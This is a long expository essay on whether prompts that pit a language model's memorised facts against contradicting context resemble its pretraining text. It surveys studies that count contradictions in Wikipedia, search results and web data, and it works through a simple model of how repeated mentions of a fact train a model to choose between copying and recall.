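# Whether conflicting information in pretraining text makes conflict prompts in-distribution for language models

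## Conflict prompts, the off-distribution objection, and the reply from web text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network processes one stretch of text at a time, called the training window, and each prediction can draw directly only on earlier text in the same window. Text from previous windows can affect the prediction only through the weights.

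A language model can produce a fact by recall or by copying. If "Warsaw" has followed "the capital of Poland is" many thousands of times in the training text, the weights store the association, and the model can recall "Warsaw" from them alone. Facts stored in the weights are called parametric knowledge, or memory. The model can also copy an answer that appears earlier in the context window, even if the fact never occurred in training, such as the birthplace of an invented person. Next-token prediction rewards both. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that when a document states a fact twice, the model has to recall it the first time but can either recall or copy it the second time. A pathway is a part of the model's computation that can produce an answer from one of these two sources, the weights or the context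 window.

Which pathway does a model use, and when? A common way to find out is a prompt like this one, from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*:

"The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"

Recall leads to Warsaw and copying leads to London, so the completion shows which one the model followed. A conflict prompt is a prompt that a researcher has written so that two sources of an answer give different answers. Arbitration is whatever computation determines which source the output follows. It need not be a separate component, since each pathway might simply add to the score of its own candidate, with the higher-scoring candidate becoming the output. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) describes the situation in roughly those terms, as an interplay of mechanisms in which one dominates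 the final prediction.

### Why researchers make the sources disagree

If the first sentence of the prompt says Warsaw instead of London, the model answers "Warsaw", but this doesn't show whether it copied the answer from the prompt, recalled it from its weights, or did both. Most factual text probably agrees with what the model has stored in its weights, so we learn little about the model's pathways by watching it read ordinary pages.

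Researchers can test each pathway alone. A question with no preceding statement tests recall. A paragraph about a person who was absent from training, followed by a question about that person, tests copying. Kim and colleagues run both tests on the models they train. The results show that a model *can* recall and *can* copy, but not which it does when both are possible. To find that out, Kim and colleagues, like most other researchers, use a third test in which the paragraph contains a false value for a fact the model has learned.

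A conflict prompt can show whether a model favours its memory or the prompt only if the model remembers the correct answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), a study of how models process these conflicts internally, therefore first asked for each country's capital without any hint, and put a false capital in front of the question only for countries the model had got right. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reran the capitals test on 31 models and extended it to other kinds of fact, including who wrote a given book. When the prompt named a false author, small models almost never gave the correct one. But OpenAI's GPT-2 models and the open Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the authors right even without the false statement, so they had no memory for the prompt to override. For capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters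 and up recalled at least 85% of the answers, so memory and prompt did compete on those facts.

### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, sort conflicts by where the two sides are.

In a context-memory conflict, such as the Poland prompt, the text in the window disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge. Such conflicts also arise outside experiments. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and then reads a report of that final. Xu and colleagues name two main causes, facts that change after training and misinformation in what the model reads. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, also lists updated information as a common cause.

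Passages in a prompt can conflict with each other regardless of what the model remembers from training. For example, a search tool might return two articles that give different founding dates for the same company.

A conflict within memory appears when a model answers the same question differently under different phrasings. Xu and colleagues trace this partly to inconsistent training data, though later edits to the weights and the procedure for picking output tokens can also cause it. Researchers have studied it much less than context-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies, and observes that experimenters can partly control a context-memory conflict by adding text to the prompt, but lack that control over a conflict within memory.

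These three categories describe situations a model can be in, rather than kinds of text, and one disagreement can produce all of them. Suppose two web pages give different populations for the same town. If both pages are in one prompt, the conflict is between passages. If the model learned one page's figure in training and then reads the other page in a prompt, it is a context-memory conflict. If training left traces of both figures in the weights, the conflict is within memory.

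In training text, it matters where the two claims fall. A within-window conflict is a pair of disagreeing claims inside a single training window. A cross-document conflict is a pair in different documents, which normally fall in different windows. Both are natural conflicts, meaning disagreements in text that nobody wrote as a test.

### The off-distribution objection

A conflict prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask what the capital of Poland is. People do not ordinarily write this way. According to the off-distribution objection, conflict prompts differ so much from a model's training text that its behaviour on them does not show how it uses its pathways on natural inputs. If the model answers "London", a researcher learns how it handles an unusual prompt, but perhaps nothing about how it handles an encyclopedia article.

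The off-distribution objection is older than research on knowledge conflicts and comes from work on explaining classifiers, such as a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. To find out which words drove a label, researchers delete or blank out some of them and measure how far the network's confidence falls. The edited review is no longer something a reviewer would write. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that edited inputs like these are generally out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not come from the training data distribution.

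Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete earlier argument for why off-distribution inputs matter, which is that when a model does worse on edited inputs, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak when the question is about one particular trained model, because that model received different words and gave a different prediction, so the cause is clear.

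Their own argument concerns what determines a network's response to inputs it never saw in training. Suppose a network has learned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explanation works by replacing the word with a special blank marker that never occurred in training. The network still outputs something for the marker, but that output depends largely on the weights' random initial values and on settings the designers chose. The explanation therefore partly reflects these factors, although people take it to describe what the network learned from data.

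Hase and colleagues also needed to measure how far out of distribution an edited input is, and used accuracy as a "proxy". They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five different methods. Every method removed the same words, so they attributed differences in accuracy between methods to how unfamiliar the edited inputs were to the model. As a remedy, they included edited inputs in the training data. Accuracy on edited inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell by an average of 0.7 points.

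The accuracy proxy does not apply to the Poland prompt, because that prompt has no agreed right answer. Yu and colleagues call the task "ambiguous". The concern about untrained responses still applies, but it loses most of its force if the model has trained on inputs of this kind. The reply from web text is that pretraining has already provided that training, though no one intended it.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating the objection directly for conflict prompts, in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. (Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers.) The team paired 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with evidence that search engines returned, and compared the resulting 5,490 pairs with CounterFact, a popular set of template sentences about altered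 facts. CounterFact items can be very bare. In one, the claim is "Yahoo! Screen is owned by Sony" and the evidence is the same sentence. The CounterFact text was much harder for both models in the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, to predict than the real evidence. When artificial evidence contradicted a claim, the models' probabilities often moved away from what the evidence supported, but this was rare with real evidence. Hagström and colleagues conclude that studies of model internals built on such data, including those of Yu and of Ortu, may not generalise.

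Llama's unaided verdict conflicted with 97.41% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and with 58.09% of the supporting evidence from the web. The web rate is lower, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of conflicts as "rare in retrieved data". It also doesn't measure the rate in ordinary text, since fact-checkers pick claims that somebody disputes.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) make the related complaint that the usual false documents are "unrealistic". One of their examples is a passage in which the fashion designer Mary Quant, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. They instead looked for questions that a model answered wrongly from memory and gave it a real document with the right answer. Across six question sets and three models, the models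 kept their memorised answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. An earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, which swapped names in passages, had found rates of up to 20% on one of those question sets and up to 75% on another.

Realism may not fully explain this large gap. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions where the model's memory was wrong, and wrong answers are probably easier to override than right ones. They also used instruction-tuned models and chose the prompt that gave the best results. So the comparison shows that one kind of conflict is a poor guide to another, but it does not isolate unnaturalness as the cause of the gap.

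### The reply, premise by premise

The reply is that the objection has too tidy a picture of training text. The web is full of mistakes, stale figures, rumours and quarrels. A model that has learned to predict such text must have learned to cope with disagreement, and it does so all the time, so a conflict prompt only asks for something routine. Put that way it sounds like a single observation, but it takes four premises to get from messy text to an answer to the objection:

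1. Training text often disagrees, either with itself or with what the model has already learned.
2. The disagreements reach the model in a form that trains arbitration.
3. Conflict prompts engage that same arbitration.
4. Arbitration under conflict shows how the model uses its pathways on natural inputs.

Kim and colleagues come closest to publishing the first half of this argument. They wanted to find out which properties of training data produce the behaviour seen in conflict tests, and one candidate was inconsistency within a document. They write that real corpora "inevitably contain noise", such as typos and outdated statements, so earlier text is an imperfect guide and a model may learn not to always rely on it. This supports premises 1 and 2, but in different ways. In their main experiments, they added errors to artificial biographies at rates they chose, so the results can show what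 a model would learn from errors but not how many errors the web contains.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is a claim about quantity, and it could be false for a particular corpus even if the web seems messy to people who browse it. Developers filter the text they collect, and readers remember a page that got a date wrong more easily than the many pages that got it right.

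Even if disagreement is plentiful, Premise 2 fails if the claims are in the wrong places. Suppose a page gets the date of a battle wrong in its last line. When the model reaches that line, it predicts the correct date from memory, the text has the wrong one, and training adjusts the weights a little towards the wrong one. The model would have to arbitrate between the date in the window and the date in memory only if the page went on to mention the date again or refer to something that follows from it, because only then would a later token depend on which date the model followed. Isolated errors, however numerous, could therefore make a model's memory less certain without giving it any practice in arbitration.

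Even if pretraining does train arbitration, it might train several habits, each tied to its setting, such as one for corrections, another for arguments in a forum thread, and another for fiction that contradicts the real world. Premise 3 requires the Poland prompt to trigger one of these habits, or a general procedure behind them all, rather than a behavior specific to unusual short quizzes. Fouilhé and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In their tests, changing the question's phrasing, the filler text or the position of the false statement could shift a single model's results by tens of percentage points, and they suggest that arbitration is "not a stable, model-level property". This is not decisive against premise 3, because a single procedure that is very sensitive to wording would produce the same shifts. But finding arbitration in two settings is not enough to show that the same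 procedure is responsible in both.

Premise 4 generalizes from conflict prompts to all other prompts, and disagreement in the training text cannot establish that this generalization holds. Suppose two models both answer "London". One always combines recall and copying, with more weight on copying. The other normally relies on recall and gives copying extra weight only when the context contradicts what it recalls. The conflict prompt reveals a weighting that the first model also uses when the sources agree. In the second model, it reveals a special response to disagreement, so on a page that correctly names Warsaw, that model would rely on recall rather than on copying, as the test suggested. Both models could have learned these habits from natural conflicts in the training text, and the Poland prompt could be in-distribution for both.

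Showing that conflict prompts resemble training text therefore does not by itself answer the objection, which was about natural inputs in general.

### Four senses of "in-distribution"

The first three premises are meant to show that conflict prompts are in-distribution, but people use "in-distribution" for at least four different properties. A natural conflict is useful for comparison with the Poland prompt. This one is invented, but newspapers print corrections like it: "Correction: An earlier version of this article gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. The capital is Canberra."

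In the weakest sense, a text is in-distribution if it has non-zero probability. Language models give every token some positive probability at every step, so the correction and the Poland prompt both qualify, as does a page of random characters. Whether the exact string occurred in the training corpus is hardly a better test. Pythia's corpus dates from 2020, three years before Yu and colleagues published the Poland prompt, so Pythia probably wasn't trained on it. A model trained on more recent web text may well have been, because later papers quote the prompt. Even then, the model would be unlikely to learn much about conflicts from one appearance among trillions of tokens.

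A more demanding sense is typicality: the model finds the text about as predictable as it finds ordinary training text. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood per token. For a text *x* of *T* tokens it is

$$\bar{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that actually comes at position *t*, given everything before it. The value is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Perplexity, the quantity that Hagström and colleagues report, is the same measure in another form, $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$, so high perplexity means low likelihood.

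On this measure, the Poland prompt scores especially badly at one token, the false city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.9 and London 0.001 after "The capital of Poland is". The natural logarithms are about −0.1 and −6.9. In a 20-token prompt, replacing Warsaw with London lowers the average log probability by 0.34 and raises perplexity by about 40%. In a 200-token passage, the same replacement would raise perplexity by about 3.5%. This difference in length alone could explain some of the gap between short template sentences and real documents.

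A deeper problem with using likelihood to settle the dispute is that low likelihood at the conflicting token only measures the conflict itself. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the more probability a model gives the true answer, the less is left for any other. If it gives Warsaw 0.9, London can have at most 0.1. This would be so whether the model had dealt with ten million conflicts in training or none.

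False claims can be common as a class even when each one is rare. A corpus might contain a million sentences that name a country's capital, with 1% of them wrong and the errors spread evenly over 200 wrong cities. A model that matched these frequencies would give each wrong city a probability of 0.00005, even though it was trained on 10,000 wrong sentences. High likelihood also doesn't prove that a text is familiar. A page that repeats one sentence two hundred times becomes very easy to predict after the first few copies, but few people would call it typical.

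The measure is still useful if one compares the prompt with a version that has Warsaw in the first sentence. If that version also scores badly, the layout is odd even without the conflict, and the objection gains some support. An average over a whole dataset mixes the effects of layout and conflict. The newspaper correction would probably score better than the Poland prompt, because its opening words indicate that an error is coming, and Sydney is the error one would expect. That better score would not show that the model is any better at handling the disagreement once both cities have appeared.

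A third sense concerns the prompt's structure rather than its wording. The structure consists of a claim, a rival claim, and a query, which is any position where the next token depends on which claim the model follows. In the Poland prompt, the claim is in the context window, the rival is in the weights, and the query comes after "A:". The correction has the same structure. Sydney is in the context window, Canberra is in the weights (if the model has learned it), and the query comes straight after "The capital is". To predict the next token well, the model has to recall Canberra rather than copy Sydney. So if corrections and similar texts are common, the Poland prompt is in-distribution in this sense, and this is the sense in which the reply is most plausible. However, the analyst decides how coarsely to describe the structure, and a coarse enough description makes nearly any prompt resemble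 something on the web.

In the last and strictest sense, a prompt is in-distribution only if its particular combination of cues was common enough in training to have shaped the model's response. A cue is any property of a claim that a model could use to choose between claims, such as its source, its recency or how often the text repeats it. The correction contains several cues, all of which count against Sydney: the label at the front, the phrase "an earlier version", and the placement of the error before the truth. The Poland prompt has none of these. It states the false claim without qualification or retraction, then immediately asks a question. This layout resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is normally in the passage above.

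Training on corrections would reward a model for dropping a claim that is later retracted, but would leave open how to treat a false claim that is never explicitly corrected. The model would have to learn that from documents that state a falsehood plainly and then return to the subject, and these reward different behaviors. An article with a mistake in its first paragraph may give the right answer later, which rewards recalling the fact, while a novel in which London is the capital of Poland will stay consistent with that throughout, which rewards copying the earlier claim. The model's response to the Poland prompt depends on the balance between such texts and on which of their features it has learned to use.

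The argument of Hase and colleagues requires this fourth sense, because they were concerned with whether training or something else had determined the response. It is also the hardest sense to check. If the exact combination of cues was rare, the model has to extrapolate from other combinations. Where the cues in those combinations always selected the same answer, the training text does not determine which cue the model will follow when the cues select different answers.

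## How often and in what forms pretraining text disagrees

The direct test of premise 1, that training text often disagrees, would be to extract the factual claims from a pretraining corpus and count how many conflict with another claim. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a whole corpus. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, wanted to know which facts have several competing versions in training text, but judged this difficult to determine from the training data. They instead used how often editors had changed a fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and how often Wikipedia editors had undone each other's wording. These measures rank facts by how much people revise or dispute them, but don't measure how many sentences in a corpus disagree.

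However, there are several counts of disagreement in smaller or tidier collections. Their headline rates range from about 1% to 70%, mostly because they count different things.

### Contradicted facts in Wikipedia

The most useful count for premise 1 comes from Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They count atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader can check separately. They call a fact inconsistent if anything else in English Wikipedia contradicts it. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer says his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article says he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34.

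People can easily judge a contradiction once they see both statements, but they struggle to find the second one among millions of articles. The team therefore built CLAIRE, a language model with a search tool. Given a fact, CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and uses what it finds to choose the next search. In the team's benchmark tests, it could take ten steps and retrieve 15 passages per search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or generate a short explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person checks the evidence.

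Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 atomic facts drawn uniformly at random from a 1 November 2024 copy of Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 as inconsistent, and human checkers confirmed 23, a rate of 3.3% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Across all of Wikipedia, that range implies between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts.

The team describes the estimate as a lower bound because people checked only the facts that CLAIRE flagged. If CLAIRE missed a contradiction among the other 656, the study counted that fact as consistent. This lower bound does not account for sampling error. The abstract says "at least 3.3%", but 3.3% is the middle of the interval, and the data are compatible with a confirmed rate of 1.6%.

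This figure also measures inconsistency rather than error. When two articles disagree, the team counts both statements as inconsistent, although one of them may be right. The team doesn't count a falsehood that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, even though it would create a context-memory conflict for a model that had learned the truth from other websites.

The paper also gives rates by subject: 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, which should be an average of the subject rates, because even mathematics, which the paper singles out as low, is above it. An appendix describes the subject figures as covering "potentially inconsistent claims", so they may include flagged facts that nobody confirmed. Each figure must also come from a small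 number of facts, since there were only 700 in total. History plausibly contains more contradictions than mathematics, but the percentages themselves are not reliable enough to use.

Semnani and colleagues then applied the method to two datasets that other researchers had built on the assumption that Wikipedia is consistent. AmbigQA is a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia. The team turned question-answer pairs into statements and found that Wikipedia contradicted 4.0% of them (plus or minus 1.1 points). FEVEROUS is a set of claims for testing fact-checking systems, each labelled by whether Wikipedia supports it. Of the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. One concerns a French nobleman, born in 1492, who received a title in 1515. A table in another article dates the creation of the title to 1492, so a fact-checker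 who found the table first would have given the claim the opposite label.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to web text. Wikipedia's editors try to remove contradictions between articles, while nobody does the same for the web as a whole. This suggests that a random factual claim on the web is more likely to be contradicted than one in Wikipedia. But Wikipedia is unusually dense in checkable facts, and much of the web is advertising, instructions, chat and opinion, so the web could still have fewer factual contradictions per thousand words. The 3.3% figure doesn't establish how often web claims are contradicted or how many contradictions web text contains per thousand words.

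The study gives premise 1 some support. Even at the low end of its interval, one encyclopedia contains tens of millions of contradicted facts. Whether that counts as "often" depends on whether the number or the share of contradicted facts matters, since the study found no contradiction for about 97% of the facts it sampled.

### Conflicting search results

The closest thing to a general count of conflicts in text outside Wikipedia comes from search results. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that AmbigQA labels as unambiguous. Annotators read each result individually and judged whether the results gave different answers. About 25% of the questions had conflicting results, 10% had at least three different answers, and 3% had at least four. Almost 40% of questions beginning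 with "how" had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who".

Liu and colleagues deliberately count two results as conflicting if they would lead a reader to different answers, even if both statements could be true. One of their examples asks when the rapper Kendrick Lamar's first album came out, and the results point to July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. At least the first two could both be accurate if one page counts an early mixtape as an album and the other doesn't. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

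Both studies used AmbigQA, but they measured disagreement differently, so their rates of 4.0% in Wikipedia and 25% on the web don't show that the web is six times as contradictory. Semnani and colleagues checked one answer against Wikipedia and required a real contradiction, whereas Liu and colleagues compared up to ten pages with each other and accepted any difference in the answers. Comparing several pages and accepting any difference both raise the web figure.

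A newer dataset, from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), records why search results differ. It contains 458 queries with about nine top Google results each, and experts labelled each set of results with a type of conflict. According to *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which reuses the dataset, the sources agreed in 161 cases. They gave different answers that could all be correct in 115 cases, and reported opposing opinions or research results in another 115. Some sources were out of date in 62 cases. The experts attributed the disagreement to sources that were simply wrong in only five cases.

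By these labels, 65% of the queries had some kind of conflict, or 40% excluding those whose answers could all be correct. Neither figure shows how often queries have conflicting answers in general, because the researchers picked queries from existing collections that they considered prone to conflict, and some came from Liu's dataset. The sources in this sample disagreed mostly because the question was loose, the answer had changed, or people held different views, and less often because of the mistakes that people tend to emphasise when they give the reply from web text. Search engines favour reputable pages, so a raw crawl of the web probably contains a larger share of plain error.

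### Why the rates differ so much

Two older studies seem to point in opposite directions. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, found that genuine contradictions were rare. They started with simple statements, such as "Mozart was born in Salzburg", that software had extracted from 117 million web pages. They then selected the 20 relations that looked most likely to allow only one value, such as a person's birthplace, and gathered the cases where the web gave several values for the same subject. They checked about a tenth of these cases by hand and found that only 110 of the 8,844 pairs of statements that looked contradictory (1.2%) really were.

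On inspection, most of the other pairs were not contradictions. Mozart was born in Salzburg, which is in Austria. Two different people named John Smith were born in 1997 and 1883. "Born in" can be followed by a year or a city. Some of the relations also turned out to allow several values, as did a quarter of the 20 that the software had selected.

The 1.2% is therefore a share of apparent contradictions, and it doesn't measure how many statements on the web are genuinely contradicted. Counting all differing values as contradictions would have overstated the number of contradictions in this sample by a factor of 80.

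However, the difference between real and apparent contradictions matters less for next-token prediction than for fact-checking. If some pages continue "Mozart was born in" with "Salzburg" and others with "Austria", a model has to divide its probability between the two just as it would if they contradicted each other. A defender of the reply could argue that this harmless variation also gives a model practice in choosing between sources. Counting it would make the relevant text far more common, but also less like a conflict prompt, in which only one answer can be true.

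At the other extreme, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, found more than one value for 70% of the items they checked. In 2011 they collected data from 55 websites on 1,000 stocks and from 38 websites on 1,200 flights. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean. They treated times within ten minutes of each other as equal and allowed a similar tolerance for other numbers, but still found an average of more than seven different values for a stock's trading volume. Scheduled departure times averaged 1.1 values. Li and colleagues attribute nearly half of the inconsistencies to various kinds of ambiguity, 20% to out-of-date data, and 30% to what seem to be pure mistakes. For about 30% of the items, no more than half of the sites gave the correct value.

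These numbers came from databases that visitors query through a website form. A crawler collecting pretraining text would probably miss most of this data, and few other facts change by the minute.

The 70% also reflects how many sources Li and colleagues compared. An average stock item appeared on 66% of the 55 sites, or about 36 of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every source has the same independent chance $e$ of giving a deviant value. The chance that at least one of $n$ sources deviates is

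$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 3%, this gives about 6% for two sources, 26% for ten and 67% for 36. The last two figures are close to what Liu and Li found, but that doesn't show that 3% is the true rate, because real sources vary in quality and Li and colleagues found some of them sharing data, often bad data. Still, the same modest error rate can produce a low or a high conflict rate, depending on how many sources a researcher compares. A training window seldom contains ten accounts of the same fact, so the large percentages are a poor guide to what appears in one window.

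### Forms of disagreement

*Conflicts in Texts* divides natural conflicts on the web into factual conflicts and conflicts of opinion. A finer division helps in studying what a model learns from them, and it has to include two forms that fact-checkers usually ignore. The last column is a judgement about where the rival claim is likely to be, since nobody has measured this.

| Form | Example | Likely place of the rival claim |
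|---|---|---|
| Outdated value | An old page names a country's former prime minister as its prime minister. | Another document |
| Difference of scope or definition | One page gives a city's population within its official limits, another includes the suburbs. | Another document |
| Difference of measurement | One estimate puts the deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 million, another at over 100 million. | Another document, or the same passage if the author compares estimates |
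| Plain error | Costa is 29 in 1936, although he was born in 1902. | Usually another document |
| Dispute | One economist writes that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and another denies it. | Another document, or the same article or thread |
| Quoted falsehood with rebuttal | "Many people believe that bats are blind. They can see." | The same passage |
| Fiction and hypotheticals | In a novel, Germany wins the Second World War. | Most other documents on the subject |

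The boundaries between forms of disagreement are not sharp. For example, a company's founding date can look like an error when one page counts from its first workshop and another from its legal registration.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, report shares for some of these forms in ordinary web pages. They built a test of whether models remember both versions of an obscure fact on which sources differ. They ran a standard quality filter over a web corpus and, unusually, kept the part it rejected. A language model then compared documents that shared a topic or a named entity, and marked pairs giving incompatible values for the same attribute of the same subject. In one pair, IMDb gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, while a site called Poem of Quotes gives 27 August. Pan and colleagues generated questions from 4,127 such pairs, checked them with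 a web-searching model and human reviewers, and ended up with 1,094 questions about 402 conflicts.

They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sort the conflicts by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Underlying conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope or definition | 175 | 44% |
| Change over time, or unclear event boundaries | 103 | 26% |
| Direct disagreement between reports | 94 | 23% |
| Measurement or estimation | 30 | 7% |

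Two reports disagree directly when no difference in date or definition explains the conflict. For example, one account of a 2012 vote on same-sex marriage in New Zealand's parliament gives 78 votes in favour, and another gives 80.

These shares describe a benchmark sample, not a whole corpus. Pan and colleagues kept a conflict only if independent, authoritative sources supported both sides. That rule removes most plain errors, because a reputable source will rarely support a date that one careless page got wrong. The sample also leaves out fiction and rebuttals, and the shares don't measure how many documents disagree. The documents themselves come from the part of the web that a developer using this filter would have thrown away.

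Still, the training data of large models probably included both sides of many of these conflicts. The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them any documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for another 45.3%.

Semnani and colleagues classified a larger collection of 331 Wikipedia contradictions, gathered separately from the random sample. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7%, and 42% of those were off by exactly one, often in a year. Differing definitions accounted for only 10.6%. These results differ from Pan's partly because Semnani's categories mostly describe what kind of detail differs, while Pan's describe why it differs. The teams also used different selection rules. Semnani's team told people to look for context that would reconcile two statements, which removes many differences of scope, and Pan's team required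 good sources for both, which removes many careless errors. Neither set of proportions can be taken as the mix in a training corpus.

### Where the claims fall and whether the text marks them

Two properties of a conflict matter more for the rest of the argument than its topic or cause. One is whether both claims fall inside a single training window. Costa's true birth date, for example, is in a different article from the mistake about his age and, most likely, in a different window.

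Nearly all the published counts are of conflicts between documents. Liu's annotators compared different search results, Li's team different websites, and Pan's team different documents. Ritter and colleagues pooled statements from millions of pages and did not report how many contradictory pairs came from the same page. Semnani and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for information contradicting each fact, which would include the fact's own article, but they did not count contradictions within an article separately.

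No one appears to have counted how often statements within a single context window conflict in a pretraining corpus. Some researchers have studied contradictions within documents, but mainly to detect them. *WikiContradiction* (2021) is about finding Wikipedia articles that contradict themselves, and ContraDoc, a dataset described in *Conflicts in Texts*, consists of long documents with internal contradictions. A dataset of documents chosen for their contradictions can't be used to estimate how common such documents are.

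The closest available estimate of a rate comes from privacy policies. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, reports that PolicyLint, a tool that looks for contradictions, found at least one in 14.2% of 11,430 Android app policies. Most policies are probably short enough to fit in the training window of a recent model, so many of these would be within-window conflicts. But this is a rate per document, and a policy has many chances to contradict itself because it makes many overlapping statements about the same few subjects. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the figure to news articles or forum posts. It shows only that contradictions within a document can be common in at least one genre.

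The other property is whether the text marks the disagreement. A conflict is marked if the text shows how the claims relate, for instance by dating them, attributing them to different people, or correcting one of them. "The town had 9,000 inhabitants in 1950 and has 14,000 today" gives two values, but the dates explain the difference. An unmarked conflict presents both claims as plain fact.

Text can easily lose the details, such as dates, that explain why sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* describes a search for when Toyota "first" came, which returned snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, among others. The snippets often left out the context needed to reconcile such dates. Pretraining text can lose context in a similar way if a developer's software strips the date from a news page or if a training window begins halfway through a document.

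Whether a conflict is marked probably depends on where the two claims appear. An author who puts two clashing claims on the same page usually knows that they clash and says so, as in a correction, a rebuttal or a survey of rival estimates. Two people writing separate pages often don't know about each other, so neither mentions the disagreement. If so, most within-window conflicts are marked, and most unmarked conflicts are cross-document. The exceptions would be texts that nobody reads through for consistency, such as privacy policies, and texts with many authors, such as long comment threads.

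A typical conflict prompt combines the two less common properties. The Poland prompt is unmarked and fits in a single window, and other conflict prompts place two contradictory passages side by side without explaining how they relate. The published counts support premise 1 for disagreement between documents. Such disagreement supplies half of what the Poland prompt contains, a claim in the window that departs from what the model has learned elsewhere. The counts do not show how often the same page then returns to the subject, as premise 2 requires.

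## How conflicts in training text teach a model to choose between sources

Premise 2 holds only if the model trains on conflicts where a later token depends on which source the text follows. To test this, we have to look at what a model gains on each token when one context window states a fact more than once.

### What each mention of a fact rewards

A page about a hypothetical chemist, Anna Reyes, might name her birthplace twice. At the first mention, after "Anna Reyes was born in", the model can predict the city only from recall and hints such as her surname, so training strengthens the association between Reyes and the city in the model's weights.

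At the second mention, such as "Reyes returned to her native", the model can also copy the place from the first mention. Copying has an advantage early in training because one procedure works for every person, while recall needs a separate association for each fact. If pages never contradict themselves, copying is always right, so a model that copies well gains nothing from recall at the second mention.

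Now suppose that a share $p$ of first mentions is wrong and that the second mention is always right. Copying the first mention will then give the right city at most a share $1-p$ of the time. Recall isn't limited in this way, so once the model recalls cities with an accuracy above $1-p$, it predicts second mentions better by recalling than by copying. If 1% of first mentions are wrong, recall is better once its accuracy exceeds 99%.

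We can also work out how much a model loses if it only copies. The training loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. Suppose there are $N$ possible cities and the model is calibrated, so that it gives the copied city a probability of $1-p$ and spreads the remaining $p$ evenly over the others. Its average loss per repeated mention is

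$$L = -(1-p)\ln(1-p) \;-\; p\,\ln\frac{p}{N-1}$$

With $p$ at 1% and 200 cities, this loss is about 0.11 nats, nearly all of it from the one page in a hundred that contradicts itself, where the model's loss is 9.9 nats. A model that could neither copy nor recall would have a loss of $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, on every page. Copying alone removes 98% of the avoidable loss, leaving only 2% to be gained by handling the conflict.

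The model doesn't have to use the same source for every fact. Let $r$ be the chance that a recalled city is right, and suppose that errors in memory and errors on the page are independent and evenly spread. When the two cities differ, the odds that memory is right and the page wrong, rather than the reverse, are

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

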